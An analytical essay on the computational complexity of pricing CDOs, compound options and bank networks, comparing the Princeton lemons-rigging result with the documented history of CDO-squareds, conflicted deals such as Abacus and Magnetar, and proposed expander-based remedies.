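A buyer of the outer senior tranche loses about 0.03% of his claim. As with a single layer, ordinary tranches pass losses along without enlarging them. The condition on shared assets is also easier to meet, because *md*, rather than *m* alone, must be much larger than *MD*/√*N*. With binary payoffs, the outer threshold enlarges the loss a second time.

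The claim that layering greatly enlarges losses therefore depends on payoffs that jump. Real tranches come closer to having such payoffs when a small loss leads to a downgrade or a forced sale, or when a tranche covers only a thin slice of the losses.

### Options on options

Braverman and Pasricha mainly studied compound options, which are options on other options, and their results don't depend on hidden lemons. A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and a put option gives the right to sell. In one of their examples, the first option is to buy a Google share for $900 in July 2015, and the second is to buy two of those first options for $50 each in July 2014. To price the second option before July 2014, an analyst has to estimate what people will believe that month about the share price in 2015.

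In their model, the result of a coin toss becomes public on each of *n* dates. At the end, the underlying security pays $1 or nothing, according to a formula that anyone can evaluate quickly. A contract might consist of two call options, each giving the right to buy the security for 50 cents just before the last toss. If the security will pay $1 whichever way the coin falls, each call is worth 50 cents, so the contract is worth $1. If the security will pay after only one of the two results, it is worth 50 cents on average, so the calls are worth nothing.

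Repeating this for every toss gives a contract worth $1 if the formula holds for all possible sequences, and nothing otherwise. With 50 tosses, each sequence has a chance of about one in 10^15, but a single sequence that breaks the formula reduces the price from $1 to zero. To price this contract, an analyst has to determine whether the formula has any exceptions, which is an NP-hard problem.

Put options make the problem even harder. Two puts at 50 cents are worth $1 only if the security pays nothing whichever result occurs. Pricing a chain of them requires alternately checking whether some result works and whether every result works, like a player looking for a move that wins against every reply. Braverman and Pasricha proved that pricing such chains is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long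 it takes.

That result needs chains of unlimited length. For a fixed number of layers, Braverman and Pasricha considered tranches of tranches on a single debt. Each tranche pays the part of the price of the layer below that lies between *p* and *p* + δ, scaled up to a full dollar. With δ = 0.001, a change from 0.300 to 0.301 in the underlying price raises the tranche from worthless to full value. An analyst who can only simulate possible futures needs on the order of *p*/δ² simulations to detect that change, and about *p*/δ^(2*k*) with *k* layers. That comes to roughly 10^18 simulations for three layers and 10^24 for four. At a billion simulations per second, three layers would take about 30 years and four would take about 30 million.

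This bound relies on no unproven assumption, but it covers only analysts who learn about the security by simulation. Part of the difficulty arises because thin tranches magnify tiny price differences. To check whether that was the only cause, Braverman and Pasricha required every intermediate tranche to be worth either 0 or 1, and the number of simulations needed still grew exponentially with the number of layers. They left open whether a cap on how much a security can magnify its payoff would make pricing easier.

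### Networks of banks

Contracts can also form layers without anyone packaging them, because banks own each other's shares and owe each other money. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2018) considers a regulator who knows every holding and every current price. In its model, taken from the economists Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, a bank whose value drops below a threshold suffers a further sudden loss. The regulator wants to know the largest number of banks that could fail if asset prices fell by a given total amount.

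Counting the failures is easy once the new prices are known, but finding the worst way to distribute the fall is hard. In the network that Hemenway and Khanna use for their proof, each bank in one group owns one asset and fails if that asset's price drops slightly. Each bank in a second group owns shares in some first-group banks and fails only if a certain number of those banks fail. The fall does the most damage when it hits a set of first-group banks in which as many second-group banks as possible all hold shares.

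This amounts to finding a large patch of the network in which every possible link exists, which is similar to finding the dense patch that a CDO buyer looks for. The problem is NP-hard even if no bank indirectly owns part of itself. Under a further assumption about 3-SAT, no fast method can even give a good approximation. The recently announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis would not affect the NP-hardness, and they would affect the 3-SAT assumption only if the new algorithms take no more than about 2^(*n*^(3/4)) steps.

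Unlike the densest subgraph assumption, this is a worst-case result. Hemenway and Khanna note that a regulator with an accurate model of how prices move could still estimate the likely number of failures. But the regulator could not feasibly rule out an unusual fall in prices of the same size that would be far worse.

They also found a problem that more computing power would not solve. If banks own one another in a circle and outsiders hold as little as 5% of some of them, moving a 1% stake from one bank to another can shift market values by nearly 10% of the value of all the assets. A regulator who is missing a single figure can therefore badly misjudge those values.

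In *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) removed even the uncertainty about prices. Their regulator knows the shock and every contract, and only has to clear the network, which means working out what share of its debts each bank can pay. If banks owe each other only ordinary debts, a computer can do this in polynomial time.

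Credit default swaps on other banks change this, because one bank's default can give another the money to pay its debts. Suppose a bank owes $1 and its only asset is a swap that pays up to $2, in proportion to the share of its own debts that it fails to pay. If it pays two thirds of its debt, the swap brings in two thirds of a dollar, exactly enough to make that payment. But if a defaulting bank loses half of its assets to legal and other costs, no repayment share is consistent. A bank that pays in full receives nothing from the swap and so cannot pay, while one that defaults either receives enough to pay in full or has too little left after the costs to pay the assumed share. The model doesn't allow a bank to hold a swap on itself, but a loop through other banks can have the same effect.

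Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that with default costs, deciding whether a network has a solution is NP-complete, even if an approximate one will do. It is hard to distinguish networks with an exact solution from networks without even an approximate one. Without default costs, a solution always exists, but finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, always have an answer, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

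The difficulty comes from naked swaps, which pay out if a bank defaults, even though the holder owns none of its debt. If nobody holds naked swaps, a simple algorithm quickly finds an approximate solution.

Of these results, only the one about CDOs involves hidden bad assets:

| Work | What the person calculating knows | What he has to find | Hidden bad assets? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Every pool, but not which classes are lemons | Whether the seller rigged the pools | Yes | Hard on average, under the densest subgraph assumption |
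| Braverman and Pasricha | The contract and the chances of every future event | The price of a chain of options | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Hemenway and Khanna | All holdings and current prices | The most failures that a limited fall in prices can cause | No | NP-hard |
| Schuldenzucker and colleagues | All contracts and the shock | What share of its debts each bank can pay | No | NP-complete with default costs, PPAD-complete without |

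Schuldenzucker and colleagues count CDOs as a form of debt, because the payments depend only on the debts in the pool and a fixed order of priority. Once the defaults are known, a computer can therefore easily clear a CDO-squared on rigged pools by adding up the losses in each inner pool and then in the outer one. The buyer has to decide what to pay before then, which is difficult because he doesn't know which classes are lemons.

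## How opaque real resecuritizations were, and who chose the assets

Banks sold 36 CDO-squareds in 2005, 48 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. In the theorems, one seller builds identical inner CDOs from assets whose risks everyone knows, and publishes the contents of each. The real deals involved more parties, and their buyers knew much less about what was in them.

### From a mortgage to a CDO-squared

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. Lenders such as New Century made these loans and sold them to banks. A bank would pool several thousand loans and sell tranches of the pool. These tranches are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or mortgage bonds. Rating agencies gave the senior tranches their highest grade, AAA, and those sold easily. Tranches rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, were harder to sell because they took losses sooner.

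Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) to find the causes of the crisis. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how bankers created buyers for the lower-rated tranches of mortgage bonds. They pooled BBB and A tranches from many bonds in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold tranches of the new pool, most of them rated AAA. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference. At the height of the boom, CDOs bought "virtually all" of the BBB tranches. CDO managers earned fees based on the amount of assets they managed, so they were willing to pay high prices, and they drove out the institutions that had bought such tranches before.

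Issuers sold an estimated 727 CDOs of this kind between 1999 and 2007. Together these were worth $641 billion, or about $880 million each.

The new CDOs had their own BBB and A tranches, which were also hard to sell, and other CDOs became the main buyers. Many CDOs invested part of their money in other CDOs, and CDO-squareds invested most of theirs.

The FCIC traced one such path, starting with a mortgage bond that Citigroup issued from New Century loans. Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO underwritten by UBS, bought part of an A-rated tranche of that bond, along with junior tranches of many others. At least half of Kleros III's own tranches rated below AAA then went into other CDOs. A borrower's monthly payment could therefore pass through the mortgage bond, Kleros III and another CDO before it reached an investor.

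Synthetic CDOs copied the risk of existing bonds. One BBB tranche of the same Citigroup bond initially had $12 million of principal, but synthetic CDOs held more than $50 million of credit default swaps on it. If the tranche failed, investors in those CDOs would lose more than four times as much as the tranche's own holders.

Banks also bought parts of their own CDOs. According to the FCIC, the arranging firms increasingly kept the senior tranches, other CDOs took the middle ones, and hedge funds bought the riskiest. IRE's *Collateralized debt obligations fueled financial crisis* (2010), a notice from an association of investigative reporters, summarizes ProPublica's findings that Merrill Lynch, Citigroup, UBS and others created new CDOs to buy the risky pieces of old ones. A sale to the bank's next CDO did not test the assets' price as a sale to an outside investor who had examined them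 would have.

### How much there was to read

In his 2009 speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that an investor in a CDO-squared would have to read more than a billion pages to fully understand what was in it.

His figures for a typical deal are 5,000 mortgages in a mortgage bond, 150 mortgage bonds in a CDO and 125 CDO tranches in a CDO-squared. A prospectus is 200 pages long for a mortgage bond and 300 for a CDO or CDO-squared. An investor in one CDO would need to read its prospectus and those of its 150 mortgage bonds, a total of 30,300 pages.

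Haldane's formula for the CDO-squared multiplies the 200 pages of each mortgage bond's prospectus by the 300 pages of each CDO's prospectus, but a reader would need to add them. The correct total is 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million pages.

| Security | Mortgages underneath, at most | Pages in Haldane's table | Pages if added layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bond | 5,000 | 200 | 200 |
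| CDO | 750,000 | 30,300 | 30,300 |
| CDO-squared | 93.75 million | 1,125,000,300 | 3,787,800 |

At two minutes a page, 3.8 million pages would still take one person about 63 years of full-time work.

Haldane counts mortgages as if no two CDOs held the same bond, and counts pages as if every prospectus were new. But the CDOs must have shared many bonds, because 125 CDOs with 150 bonds each would otherwise need 18,750 different mortgage bonds. Goldman Sachs, one of the leading firms in the business, issued 93 in 2006 and 2007 together. If the inner CDOs drew on 1,000 mortgage bonds, a buyer would have about 238,000 pages to read, or four years' work for one person. A team at a large bank could manage that, and could reuse most of the work for the next deal.

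Reading the documents is also a different kind of problem from the one in the Princeton result. The number of pages grows in proportion to the number of documents, so a buyer with twice the staff can read twice as much, but the work of searching for a hidden dense patch can grow far faster than any increase in staff or computers. Haldane's estimate shows how much reading it took to collect the facts that Arora and colleagues assume their buyer already has.

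### How buyers and rating agencies valued the deals

Few buyers did that reading. Most relied on ratings, which agencies produced by simulation. An analyst assigned each bond in a pool a chance of default, usually inferred from the bond's own rating, and assumed some correlation between bonds. A computer then drew thousands of random outcomes and counted how often losses reached each tranche.

The people who built the deals relied on the same ratings. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs mostly for Merrill Lynch, told the FCIC that the stability of the ratings had lulled him and many investors. Michael Lamont, who had helped run CDOs at Deutsche Bank, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions. The agencies assumed that if one mortgage bond went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

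Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed that dividing a pool into tranches magnifies any error in the estimated risk of its assets. They concluded that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default rates and of how defaults were linked.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage-bond tranches, and its senior tranche loses money if more than 20 of them default. The table gives the probability of that loss for two default rates. In the middle row, defaults follow the Gaussian copula described earlier, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of bonds.

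| How the bonds' defaults are linked | Each bond defaults with probability 5% | Each bond defaults with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 1 in 50 million | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 2.5% | 12% |
| All default together | 5% | 10% |

An analyst who assumes that defaults are independent and occur at a 5% rate will estimate almost no risk. If the true rate is 10%, the risk is about 40,000 times that estimate. If the 5% rate is right but the correlation is 0.2, the risk is more than a million times the estimate.

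The bonds' default rate is also an estimate, which depends on the default rate of the underlying mortgages. Suppose a bond starts to lose money when more than 15.5% of the loans in a large pool default, and the loans have the same correlation of 0.2. If each loan has a 5% probability of default, the bond does too. If the loans' probability is 7%, the bond's is about 10%. An error of two percentage points in the loans' default rate would therefore move the analyst from the left column to the right one. A CDO-squared adds another layer of this dependence.

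The bonds turned out to be closely linked, and borrowers defaulted together in large numbers across the regions where subprime lending was concentrated. A buyer with unlimited computing power who used the same default rates and correlations would have reached the same wrong price, so this error is unrelated to hidden patches.

Using ratings as inputs also made cherry-picking easy within a single deal. If a model treats all BBB bonds alike, a seller can fill a pool with the worst BBB bonds on the market without changing the model's output. The buyer could catch this by examining each bond, without comparing the pool with others.

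### Who chose the assets

Several banks let investors who were betting against a CDO help choose its assets. The best-documented case is Abacus 2007-AC1, a synthetic CDO that Goldman Sachs sold in 2007. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. wanted to bet against subprime bonds. Goldman let it help select the bonds that the deal would insure, and Paulson then took the entire short side.

According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that drew on the banks' internal emails, Goldman did not disclose this to the other investors or to the Moody's analyst in charge of the rating. Two European banks, ABN Amro and IKB, lost almost $1 billion within months. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in 2010, Goldman replied that the investors had received extensive information about the underlying bonds. It later paid $550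 million to settle and, as the magazine Financial Advisor reported, acknowledged that its marketing materials contained "incomplete information."

Goldman also bet against its own deals. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it marketed the CDOs Hudson 1, Anderson and Timberwolf I without telling buyers that it held a substantial part of the bet against them. Its earlier Abacus deals used the same arrangement. In the first, worth $2 billion, a third of the swaps referred to existing CDOs. Goldman took the whole short side and had received about $930 million by 2011.

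Timberwolf was a CDO-squared. In February 2007 a senior Goldman executive asked about it and another CDO-squared, Point Pleasant: "cdo squared–how big and how dangerous." Dan Sparks, the head of the mortgage department, answered that they totaled roughly $2 billion and were "the deals to worry about." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the exchange. In March 2007 Goldman sold $300 million of Timberwolf to hedge funds run by Bear Stearns. The *Columbia Journalism Review* relayed a report that Goldman's traders began marking down the value of Timberwolf securities within a week. Sparks's reply shows that his department was already worried about the deal before the sale, though falling prices across the market could explain the quick markdown.

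Magnetar, a hedge fund in Illinois, worked on a larger scale. It says it invested in 30 CDOs between the spring of 2006 and the summer of 2007, and at least nine banks helped create them. Jesse Eisinger and Jake Bernstein of ProPublica reported that Magnetar made the deals possible by buying the riskiest tranches, pressed for riskier assets, and bet against other tranches of the same CDOs. The reporters found nothing illegal in this under the rules of the time. According to ProPublica's *U.S. Senate Investigation Gives New Details on Magnetar*, the fund helped create more than $40 billion of securities, most of which failed.

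In 2011 JPMorgan settled SEC charges over Squared CDO 2007-1, a Magnetar deal that consisted mainly of swaps on other CDOs. The SEC alleged that the marketing materials described the assets as chosen by an independent firm and omitted that Magnetar had helped choose them while holding a $600 million bet against the deal. Later that year the SEC charged Citigroup over Class V Funding III, alleging that the bank had influenced the choice of about half of the assets in the $1 billion CDO and then bet against that half.

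| Deal | What the seller left out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus 2007-AC1 (Goldman) | Paulson helped to choose the bonds and held the bet against them | Goldman paid $550 million and acknowledged "incomplete information" |
| Hudson 1, Anderson, Timberwolf I (Goldman) | Goldman was betting against them | Findings in the Senate report |
| Squared CDO 2007-1 (JPMorgan) | Magnetar helped to choose the assets and bet against the deal | JPMorgan paid $153.6 million without admitting or denying the charges |
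| Class V Funding III (Citigroup) | Citigroup influenced the choice of assets and bet against them | Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the charges |

A federal judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve the Citigroup settlement in 2011, partly because it included no admission and so gave him no established facts by which to judge it. An appeals court overruled him in 2014.

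As in the Princeton model, someone who knew more than the buyers put bad assets where they would benefit him most. But the model's seller hides bad assets by how he distributes them over many pools, whereas these sellers hid the fact that someone betting against the assets had helped choose them. One honest sentence in the marketing materials would have told buyers what they needed to know, and no analysis of the list of bonds would have revealed it.

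### How the deals performed

The analysis firm PF2 Securities Evaluations compared Magnetar's CDOs with similar ones from the same period. By the end of 2008, 96% of Magnetar's deals were in default, versus 68% of the others. If deals defaulted independently, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons of this size.

Deals that hold similar bonds do not default independently, however, and a hedge fund that prefers risky CDOs may end up with worse ones even if it has no part in choosing their assets. Magnetar says defaults do not necessarily show the quality of the underlying assets. So the comparison supports the claim that Magnetar's deals were worse than average, but it is weaker evidence of why.

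Of PF2's two numbers, the 68% of ordinary deals that defaulted within about two years matters more for the Princeton theory. In the model, rigged pools fail and clean ones survive, and in the example with 1,000 pools, the most harmful arrangement made about 21% of them fail. But with 68% of ordinary deals defaulting, something was wrong with nearly all of the pools.

The size of the losses suggests the same. For her Harvard undergraduate thesis, *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), Anna Katherine Barnett-Hart collected data by hand on 735 CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar assets to find out why they did so badly. She put financial institutions' write-downs on CDOs at $542 billion by early 2009. Dividing this by the $641 billion issued would not give a loss rate, because the two figures cover different sets of securities and write-downs follow market prices as well as missed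 payments. But in the model, a seller who puts 600 lemons in a pool of 10,000 leaves an ordinary senior tranche only about 3% short, and hundreds of billions in write-downs need bad loans on a far larger scale.

Thin tranches narrow this gap, since a BBB tranche of a mortgage bond can fail almost as abruptly as a binary CDO. Even so, a few lemons in each pool would have caused scattered failures, but most deals failed together.

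The pattern of losses also fits the model poorly. In the model, the seller sells the senior claims and keeps the rest. But Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, three of the largest arrangers, kept senior tranches that they thought were almost free of risk, and the FCIC names them among the biggest losers. A bank that had knowingly rigged its pools would have sold those tranches first. Goldman fits the model better, because it sold what it could and bet that prices would fall.

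Capital rules gave banks a reason to hold such tranches regardless of what they thought of the loans. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, examined the Recourse Rule, a US regulation that lowered the capital a bank needed against the highest-rated CDO tranches. He estimated that restoring the solvency of the large banks that had commented on the draft rule would have cost up to $66 billion by early 2009. His explanation does not depend on hidden lemons or a limit on computation.

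### Whether limited computing power played a part

Arora and colleagues' result can explain any of these losses only if the seller knows which assets are bad, the contents of all the seller's pools are public, many pools draw on the same classes of asset, and the buyer knows the probabilities. The market only partly met these conditions.

**What sellers knew.** Goldman usually had outside firms check a sample of the loans it bought, and it expected a certain share to default. But in early 2007 it hired firms to re-examine every loan in pools from certain lenders so that it could return the bad ones for a refund. The share of its subprime loans whose borrowers missed a payment within three months of purchase had risen from 1% to 5%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that an analyst recommended returning 26% of the loans in one New Century pool.

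By then Goldman knew which lenders' loans were bad, which is roughly what the seller knows in the model. It had learned this by paying people to read loan files, and a buyer with access to the files could have done the same. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that by the middle of 2006 Greg Lippmann, a trader at Deutsche Bank, was describing some of the assets under CDOs as "crap" and "pigs". He also warned colleagues and some clients.

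Goldman typically offered its mortgage bonds to the public but sold its CDOs privately. A real buyer received documents for the deal being offered, whereas the buyer in Arora and colleagues' model sees every pool the seller has issued. They argue that assuming full transparency strengthens their negative result, because a buyer who sees less can do no better. That is true, but the assumption makes the model a weaker explanation of the crisis, because a buyer who never sees the network cannot attempt the hard computation.

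Zuckerman points out that pools of credit default swaps often share assets, while pools of mortgages do not. The Citigroup bond, for example, had swaps written on it worth more than four times its value. The synthetic part of the market therefore looked most like the model's network, and it was also the least visible. The data firm Dealogic counted at least $108 billion of synthetic CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007, but the true amount was much higher because many trades never appeared on any exchange's records.

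Buyers and rating agencies had the wrong default rates and correlations, as the table above shows. Those errors alone could raise a risk from one in millions to several percent.

The number of pools matters too. Goldman issued 27 CDOs in 2006 and 2007, few enough for a complete search. There are about 134 million ways to choose a group from 27 pools. For each group, a program can count how often each bond appears and pick out the most frequent ones, without going through every possible set of bonds. With Haldane's 150 bonds in each pool, the whole search takes about 540 billion simple steps, or nine minutes at a billion steps a second.

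The search would not have told a buyer much, because similar overlaps arise by chance. Suppose that each CDO draws its 150 bonds at random from 1,000, and that good bonds default independently 5% of the time. If the payoff threshold is three standard deviations above the average number of defaults, eight or nine lemons give a pool an even chance of failing. In any five pools, about 27 bonds will appear in at least three by chance. Any 20 of those bonds fill at least 60 places, an average of 12 per pool, which is more than the eight or nine a seller would need.

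An honestly assembled portfolio of this size therefore has patches dense enough to do harm throughout, and only better information about the bonds would have helped the buyer.

A complete search across all 727 CDOs is infeasible, so computational hardness might have mattered here. But no single seller controlled them all, and the quick tests described earlier would still run. Comparing the CDOs two at a time means checking about 264,000 pairs, which takes a laptop seconds, but it requires a list of their contents in one place, and that was missing.

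Missing data, wrong models and conflicts of interest can each explain a large part of the losses on their own. Limited computing power would have mattered only to a buyer who had already overcome all three problems, and no such buyer appears in the record.

Arora and colleagues do not claim that the kind of rigging they describe caused the crisis. The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* says that testing for their effect in historical data "may prove difficult," especially because the market was not fully transparent. The task is easier in one way than it was for buyers in 2007, because the defaults have now happened. An analyst could identify the lenders and regions whose loans did worst and count how often they appear together in one seller's pools. The calculation is quick, but it requires the contents of every pool the seller issued,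 including private placements and swaps. The analyst would also have to separate loans that the seller knew were bad from loans that the recession turned bad. Even if the bad loans were clustered in certain pools, that might only mean that a CDO manager seeking the highest yields had kept buying from the same few lenders.

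## Designs, later checks and rules that limit rigging

A buyer who fails to find the rigged pools before paying gets another chance when borrowers default, because he can then see which loans went bad. The 2012 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* covers this in an appendix. How much the defaults help him depends on how sharply lemons differ from good assets.

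### When losses expose the rigged pools

In the simple model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, while the chance that all the assets in a good class of 100 default is about one in 10^30. Once the defaults are public, the buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes and count how many lemons each pool held. The earlier example has 100,000 classes of 100 assets, including 1,000 lemon classes, and 1,000 pools. Random pooling would put about 100 lemons in each pool, give or take 10, but the 250 rigged pools hold 400 each.

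Counting how many failed CDOs contain assets from each class can identify the lemon classes, even without records of individual loans. About 212 CDOs fail, and all but one of them are rigged. A lemon class has assets in about 84 of the failed CDOs, while a good class has assets in about 21. The appendix gives the general rule that if the safety margin is so wide that honest CDOs almost never fail, the failed CDOs are the rigged ones.

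A seller who wants to stay hidden afterwards therefore has to put fewer lemons in each pool. The paper gives a limit of 2√(*D* log *M*), which is 526 in the example, but that is too high to hide the rigging at this size. Even with 400 lemons in each rigged pool, about 125 pools end up with more than 5,200 defaults, while an honest seller with the same lemons would expect about one.

### When losses may not expose them

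Defaults are much weaker evidence of rigging if some good classes do as badly as lemons. In the paper's example, each good class has a default rate equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, and each lemon class has one equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 80%. Lemons then default 65% of the time on average and good assets 50%, so concentrating lemons still harms a pool. But half of the good classes also have rates above 50%, and their losses don't distinguish them from lemons.

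If 1,000 of 100,000 classes are lemons, about 49,500 good classes fall in the upper range. After the defaults, the buyer can rule out the other 49,500 good classes. Each remaining class then has about a 2% chance of being a lemon, up from 1%. The buyer still has to search for a patch, but in a network with about half as many classes.

Arora and colleagues support this with a reduction, an argument that turns one problem into another. It uses a slightly different network, in which the number of assets varies from pool to pool and the seller adds his lemons to a random selection. The buyer can then tell from the pool sizes that the seller has added something, but he still has to find the patch. Suppose he cannot feasibly find it before any defaults in a market of *N* classes with *D* assets per pool. By Theorem 10, he also cannot feasibly find it after the defaults in a market of 2*N* classes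 with 2*D* assets per pool, if about half of the classes default, including all the lemons.

The proof starts with a network with no known outcomes. It adds *N* new classes and links the pools to them at random until each pool has about as many new assets as old ones. It then assumes that every old class defaulted and every new class paid. The result looks like a market of 2*N* classes after the defaults. Anyone who could find the patch there could also find it in the original network, because he could add the new classes and invent the outcomes himself. Knowing the real outcomes therefore helps him no more than being allowed to ignore half of the classes.

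Theorem 11 extends this to classes with different default rates. It requires that, for every possible rate, good classes be at least half as likely as lemon classes to have it. In the example, they are exactly half as likely to have any given rate between 50% and 80%. The average rates of the two kinds must also differ by a fixed amount, and the patch must be hard to find before the defaults. Under these conditions, a seller can impose the extra losses on buyers, who cannot feasibly find the patch even after the defaults.

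The theorem is weaker than the claim about detection before the sale. The paper does not prove it from the densest subgraph assumption, so it needs a separate assumption that locating the patch is hard. A buyer may also be able to tell that the seller has rigged something without being able to prove where. That could be enough for him to stop dealing with the seller, but not to win a lawsuit.

The theorem also applies only if the safety margin is a fixed number of standard deviations, rather than a number that grows with the market. With a margin of three standard deviations, the binary CDOs in the earlier example cost buyers about $101,000 even when the seller was honest, compared with $50,000 for the bare assets. So a seller can hide rigging after the event only with a contract that wary buyers have reason to refuse.

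Lemons that resemble good assets also add fewer defaults, so the seller needs more of them. In the paper's example, each lemon adds 0.15 defaults on average instead of 0.5, and the seller needs 1,000 lemons instead of 300 to give a pool of 10,000 assets an even chance of failing. The market has only 1,000 lemon classes, and a pool takes at most one asset from each class, so every rigged pool would have to include an asset from every lemon class. Any two rigged pools would then share about 1,800 classes, while two randomly chosen pools would share 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. A buyer would notice that overlap before paying.

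A larger market with more lemon classes gives the seller more room, but the trade-off remains. If he needs 3.3 times as many lemons in each rigged pool, the patch produces about 120 times as many extra four-cycles. To keep the number of extra four-cycles the same, he can rig only about one eleventh as many pools.

### A fine for dense patches

The contract mentioned earlier, which fines the seller for any patch denser than random pooling would produce, would let buyers search for years, knowing which assets had defaulted. A seller who rigged his pools would have to worry that better algorithms could later expose him.

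Arora and colleagues point out that an innocent seller may have to pay the fine. Suppose an honest seller markets 50 of his 1,000 pools as high-yield and fills them from the riskiest 20,000 of his 100,000 classes. Each of those pools takes 10,000 assets from a group that would supply 2,000 by chance, so the seller owes the fine for doing what he advertised. Restricting the fine to patches whose classes defaulted unusually often would not protect him, since risky classes do default more often. Exempting patches declared in advance would let a dishonest seller declare a high-yield range and hide his lemons in it.

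In a portfolio of ordinary size, such as 27 CDOs of 150 bonds each (Goldman issued about that many CDOs in two years), patches dense enough to do harm arise by chance almost everywhere, so the trigger would have to be very high. And if lemons resemble good classes, as Theorem 11 requires, a dishonest seller may never have to pay because no one can find his patch. The clause works best when lemons fail so visibly that buyers would have caught the seller without it.

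### A fixed network that leaves nothing to rig

Barak's reply to Irwin was that an honest seller has no known short proof that an arbitrary portfolio is free of dense patches. Zuckerman avoids this problem by having the seller use a network that mathematicians can construct and prove to contain no dense patches. The seller may still decide which asset goes in which position, and the buyer only has to check that the portfolio matches the published network, which is easy. A seller might adopt the network voluntarily to attract buyers, or a regulator might require it.

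In this version of the model, each of the *N* single assets goes into *C* of the *M* pools, and each pool holds *D* assets. At most 2*n* of the assets are lemons. A pool is a unique neighbour of a group of assets if it holds exactly one of them. The network is a unique-neighbour expander if every group of at most 2*n* assets has at least *C* − *k* unique neighbours per member, for some number *k* well below *C*. In such a network, a group of *s* assets, for *s* up to 2*n*, has *sC* links to pools, and at most *sk* of them lead to pools that hold two or more of its members.

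Let *g* be the difference between the expected payments of a good asset and a lemon, and consider the tranche of every pool that covers payments from *a* to *b*. Theorem 3.1 says that if the pools follow such a network, moving the 2*n* lemons from any set of positions to any other changes the total expected value of these tranches by at most 2*nkg*. As a share of the most they could pay, that is

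2*nkg* / (*M*(*b* − *a*)).

Across all tranches of all pools, the changes add up to at most 4*nkg*, a share 4*nkg*/(*MD*) of everything the pools could pay. With no restriction on the network, the limit for a single tranche would be 2*nCg*, the total value the pools lose to lemons. The expander multiplies this limit by *k*/*C*.

The proof rests on counting. However the seller places his lemons, they have 2*nC* links to pools. At least 2*n*(*C* − *k*) of these lead to pools with a single lemon, and all such pools lose the same amount. Two placements can therefore differ only in what happens to the remaining 2*nk* links, where lemons share a pool. One more lemon never lowers a tranche's expected payment by more than *g*, so the total difference is at most 2*nkg*. (The published proof also uses 2*nk* as the limit for an intermediate sum that can reach twice that. The theorem still holds, because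 the positive and negative parts of the sum are each at most 2*nk*.)

Suppose that 200 lemons each appear in 100 of 100,000 pools, and that *k* is 60. Wherever the seller puts the lemons, at least 8,000 of the 20,000 links between lemons and pools lead to a pool with no other lemon. If a lemon costs a pool 50 cents on average, the seller's choice of positions can change the value of the tranches by at most $6,000, compared with $10,000 without the expander.

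The theorem makes more realistic assumptions about the assets than the original model. It allows for shared factors such as the economy, and lemons need not be worthless, as long as under all conditions they are at least as likely as good assets to fall short of any given payment. If lemons are only worse on average, a weaker version holds, with *g* replaced by the full expected payment of a good asset.

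The restriction on the number of lemons is much tighter. Lemons can have mostly unique neighbours only if there are more than twice as many pools as links from lemons, or 2*nC* < *M*. Since *MD* = *NC*, fewer than one asset in *D* can be a lemon, which is less than one lemon per pool on average.

Neither paper compares this with the sizes in the Princeton model, but the comparison takes only simple arithmetic. The CDO-squared example has *N*^0.8 pools and 2*N*^0.8 lemon classes of *N*^0.1 assets each, which gives 2*N*^0.1 lemons per pool. With a million asset classes, that is about eight (or about four in the 2009 version, which has half as many lemons), and the number grows with the market. The theorem does not cover this example or the one with 1,000 pools, which has 100 lemons per pool.

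It does cover some of the cases raised in the Princeton paper. If the CDO-squared example had only 2*N*^0.65 lemon classes, the average would fall below one lemon per pool once *N* passed about a million. Under the densest subgraph assumption, a seller who chose the network himself could still hide almost *N*^0.55 rigged pools in it.

The theorem concerns tranches, on which a single lemon can cost at most *g*. The theorem's error, as a share of the tranche's value, grows as the tranche gets thinner. A binary CDO's payment behaves like an extremely thin tranche scaled up to full size, so the guarantee is weakest for binary CDOs, which gave the largest losses in the Princeton paper.

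The known constructions also need enormous markets. Most random networks expand very well, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify that a given one does, so Zuckerman relies on an explicit construction by Venkatesan Guruswami, Christopher Umans and Salil Vadhan. If we plug a million assets, 100,000 pools and 100 pools per asset into his Theorem 4.1, it doesn't improve on the limit of 2*nCg* for even one lemon. With a trillion assets, 100 billion pools and 1,000 pools per asset, it improves on that limit for at most 26 lemons. The hiding places in the Princeton result also appear only at sizes far beyond any real market.

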